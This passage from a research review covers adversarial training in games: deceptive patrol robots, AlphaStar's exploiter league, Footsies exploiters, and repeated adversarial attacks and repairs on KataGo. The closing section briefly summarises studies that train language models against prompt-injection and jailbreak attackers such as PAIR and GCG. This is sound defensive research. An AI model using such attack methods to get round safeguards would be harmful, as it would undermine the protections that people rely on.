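However, that patrol walks from one end of the corridor to the other and back. Suppose an attack on room 1 takes five steps and starts just as the robot leaves. Under the observer's model, the robot has a 1/2 + 1/8, or 62.5%, chance of returning in time, but it actually always returns after exactly six steps. An intruder who remembers the robot's direction would therefore succeed every time, so the deception protects the room only from intruders who don't remember it.

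John and colleagues also designed patrols to maximise the chance of catching an intruder who attacks at the place and time worst for the patroller. In a university building in Coimbra with 18 patrol points, hidden states raised this chance from 6% to 26% for an attack that takes 159 seconds. On a map of 12 police patrol points in San Francisco, where the robot could travel directly between any two, the chance rose only from 17.3% to 18.1%. The improvement is largest where few routes connect the patrol points.

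Those percentages apply to an intruder who sees where the robot is but can't tell which hidden state it is in. Ward's learner takes in a short history of the robots' distances and speeds, which could reveal a robot's direction. John and colleagues note that inferring the hidden states from the robot's path is difficult, and they leave the study of intruders who attempt it to future work. So the deception is proven to work against one simple kind of observer, but it hasn't been tested against an opponent like Ward's.

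Some facts are hard for an agent to hide because it has to act on them. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) studies a drone that guards four targets and has to fly back to a distant base to recharge. The attacker can't see the battery level, but it can see the drone heading for its base and strike while it is away. When Mareddy trained the drone and the attacker together, the drone stopped about 25% of attacks in the first half of training and 9% in the second, as the attacker settled on a method that worked.

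An unpredictable recharging schedule might help, but it can't make up for a battery that is too small. In a separate test with a hand-written defender and a worst-case attacker, the drone stopped no attacks with 12 units of energy or fewer, and about 70% with 28 or more. Mareddy has not yet finished the experiments that would show whether an attacker with a memory times its attacks to the drone's recharging trips, or whether the drone can learn to disguise those trips.

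## Whether training against exploiters removes the weakness

An agent retrained against opponents that exploit it can still lose to a new attacker, as the first experiments with adversarial policies showed. Retraining should work if the agent loses because it has never met an opponent like the one that beats it, but a fair test needs an attacker trained after the retraining is complete.

### Choosing the opponents

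An agent that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again to beat scissors. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) calls this an arms race, because each generation discards all earlier opponents. As an alternative, it examines keeping every earlier adversary in a pool and picking from it at random.

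Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) also uses a pool, but favours opponents that still beat the agent. McDonald and colleagues used a simple version for the fighting game *Footsies*:

1. Save a copy of the agent at regular intervals, in a pool with room for 16. Once the pool is full, new copies replace old ones at random.
2. Play 80% of training games against the current version of the agent and 20% against the pool.
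3. Estimate the agent's win rate p_i against each stored copy i, and pick that copy with a probability proportional to √(1 − p_i).

For example, suppose the agent beats one copy 84% of the time and another 36%. The weights are √0.16 = 0.4 and √0.64 = 0.8, so it meets the harder copy twice as often. A copy it always beats has a weight of 0.

Training against old opponents leaves less time for training against stronger new ones. In the card game Big 2, agents that trained against their current selves won 43.5% of games against a scripted strategy called Smart, while those that trained against saved copies of themselves won 40.6%. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) suggests that the variety of opponents might help with longer training. The comparison used fixed opponents, so it measures playing strength, not resistance to an opponent that searches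 for weaknesses.

Past copies may also share the agent's blind spots. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar, its *StarCraft II* program, in a league that included exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in others. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes the three kinds of agent in this league:

- **Main agents** play themselves and past members of the league, with more games against those that still beat them. The final program comes from this group.
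- **Main exploiters** play only the main agents, and need only find some way to beat them.
- **League exploiters** play the whole league, looking for weaknesses that its members share.

When an exploiter wins often enough or runs out of training time, a copy joins the pool and the main agents have to learn to beat it. The exploiter then restarts from an agent trained on human games. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) says this restart adds variety to the league.

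Players often leave a gap in a wall of buildings so that their own units can get through, and AlphaStar learned to defend better by plugging the gap with a single unit. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals credits ordinary reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters for this.

A league needs a lot of computing. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that in a rebuilt version of AlphaStar's league, a single period of exploiter training took more than 10 days with the original number of training steps. DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. That ranking measures its strength against people, and a new exploiter trained against the finished agent might do much better than they did.

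Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, train an agent to adapt to each opponent after a few games. They generate its training opponents automatically:

1. The agent plays a few games against an opponent and adjusts its policy to exploit what it sees.
2. The opponent trains to minimise what the adjusted agent wins. It therefore becomes hard to exploit even for an agent that has adapted to it.
3. The software adds more opponents that play well but behave as differently as possible from the ones it already has.
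4. The agent trains against a sample of all these opponents. Its goal is to do well after adjusting, not before.

The method was tested in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, with three adjustments allowed per opponent. The agent won an average of 1.34 units a game from a player who always calls. Against a near-optimal player, it lost an average of 0.03, while the best of the other methods lost 0.36.

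These tests measure how well the agent exploits others, and none of them included an opponent trained to exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent settled near the unexploitable equal mix rather than exactly on it, because it could adapt faster from there. An opponent might also exploit this adaptability by playing one way until the agent adjusts and then switching. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) has a similar aim and trains against a league of deliberately flawed players and its own past versions.

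### Trained exploiters in Footsies

McDonald and colleagues did train exploiters against finished agents. They first trained *Footsies* agents with four methods, all based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning:

- PPO with a fixed bonus for making varied choices
- PPO with a bonus that fades to zero during training
- EMAgnet, which pulls the agent towards a running average of its own past versions
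- PFSP, with the pool of 16 saved copies

Each method ran five times from different random starting points. Each finished agent was then frozen, and three exploiters trained against it, which made 15 exploiters per method.

All the agents won few games against their exploiters. EMAgnet's agents did worst, with the most losses and the fewest draws. PFSP's agents won more games than EMAgnet's (p = 0.048) and drew more (p = 0.045), after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the two methods were equal, a difference that large would appear about one time in twenty. Neither method differed significantly from either kind of PPO.

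The agents also played one another, with 2,400 games for each pair of methods. EMAgnet beat both kinds of PPO, even though exploiters did better against EMAgnet than against PPO. Winning more games is therefore not a measure of robustness, and a designer who relied only on these matches might have chosen the agent that is easier to exploit. However, the gap in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO is too small to be sure of.

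Comparing PFSP with PPO with the fading bonus is the fairest test of adding past opponents, because both methods use the same learning rate, bonus and network. EMAgnet used different settings, so its opponents may not explain why it did worse than PFSP. Playing against saved copies made the agents better in direct matches but not significantly harder to exploit. But with five runs per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

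McDonald and colleagues warn that they tuned all four methods only lightly, and they make no firm claim about which is best. The trained exploiters give only a lower bound on exploitability. The results count only wins, losses and draws, so they do not show whether the exploiters won through timing. None of the four methods included an exploiter during training, so a full league might do better.

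### Repeated repairs to a Go program

Researchers have tested repairs for learned weaknesses most thoroughly in Go. Go is turn-based, so the results are about these weaknesses in general, not about timing.

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor. After they gave KataGo a rule against passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

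A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. An amateur would capture the small group first, and amateurs do beat this attacker.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did the same with later versions:

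| KataGo version | Extra training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's wins when KataGo searches 4,096 steps per move | Attacker's wins when KataGo searches further |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the ring repair | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million steps |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

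The repairs worked against known attacks. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December version won only 3% against the May 2024 version, which had trained on positions from that attacker's games. But a slightly different ring attack then won 75%.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December version. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, although they judge this version superhuman with 64 or more.

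They next tried a more intensive repair: nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 search steps, and could still beat the earlier ones.

The attacker from the final round still won 59% of games at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. Two new attackers, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% at 512 steps. At 4,096 steps they won only 4% and 5%, so the repair did protect KataGo against these two when it could search deeply.

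The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original version beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 steps.

All nine attackers used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person can use one defence against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than the danger of being surrounded. By the end, it had played many games against ring attacks and still lost to another one, which weakens the simplest version of the missing-experience explanation.

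Using a different kind of neural network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

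### Whether each exploit costs more to find

Wang and colleagues defend this kind of training. Their attacker needed more computing for each point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They suggest that with much more such training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical, even if weaknesses remained.

The amount of training needed to break official KataGo versions has not risen steadily. Breaking the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days of extra training, about a quarter of what the two earlier repaired versions took. But the attackers of December 2023 and May 2024 both started from the one trained for May 2023, so they could already build a ring. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because of its long training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack. KataGo spent well under 1% of its training games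 on these positions, which falls far short of the "much more" training that Wang and colleagues had in mind.

The nine-round experiment is a better test because far more of the training was against attackers:

| Round | Defence training (GPU-days) | Attack training (GPU-days) | KataGo's deepest search during attack training (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
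| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The compute used for the attacks varies from round to round, mainly because Tseng and colleagues stopped the rounds at different points. Rounds 6 and 8 used little, but their attackers never progressed beyond a KataGo that searched 16 steps. Rounds 1 and 9 are easier to compare. The attacker in round 1 took 238 GPU-days to reach a KataGo that searched 1,024 steps, while the one in round 9 took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 steps.

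This makes KataGo look increasingly hard to attack, but from round 4 the researchers also used a setting that probably made it play more strongly during attack training. They also think some attackers got stuck improving a poor attack, because the final attacker could beat every earlier version of KataGo.

The repair seems to have increased the training needed to beat KataGo when it searches deeply, but not when it searches little. One of the new attackers won more than 60% of games at 256 search steps after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original ring attacker had learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo. But it stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it still won only 4% at 4,096 steps. The original had reached 97% at that depth after 2,223 GPU-days. The benefit at deep search is still uncertain, because the original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days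 before it suddenly improved.

Settling the question would require training an attacker in every round to the same win rate against the same depth of search. The published rounds don't do this, so they neither confirm nor rule out a steady rise.

The difficulty of finding an exploit also protects an agent only until someone finds one. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. People can reproduce several of the later attacks too.

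The defender also needs compute to find the attacks it trains against. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train KataGo to resist them. Searches that used less compute would let a defender train against many more attacks, but attackers could use them too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which, without training an attacker, looks for situations in which an agent plays badly.

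### Attackers that keep learning

Some of the most direct recent tests of this kind of repair use language models and don't involve timing. *GPT-Red* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Models trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster than those trained against fixed attackers and ended up more robust, even in tests kept separate from training.

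*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains an attacking and a defending model together, then tests the defender with other attack methods that adapt to it. Training reduced the success rate of one method, PAIR, from 45% to 7.2%, and of another, GCG, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The researchers had concentrated on attacks written in readable language, such as PAIR's, and training reduced those the most. As in Go, training gave substantial protection, but less against attacks that differed from those in training.

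Self-play without exploiters can still produce very strong agents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained without a population of opponents held the top of the strategy game's public one-against-one ladder during a two-month trial. But two months of public play is weak evidence that no exploit exists. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.
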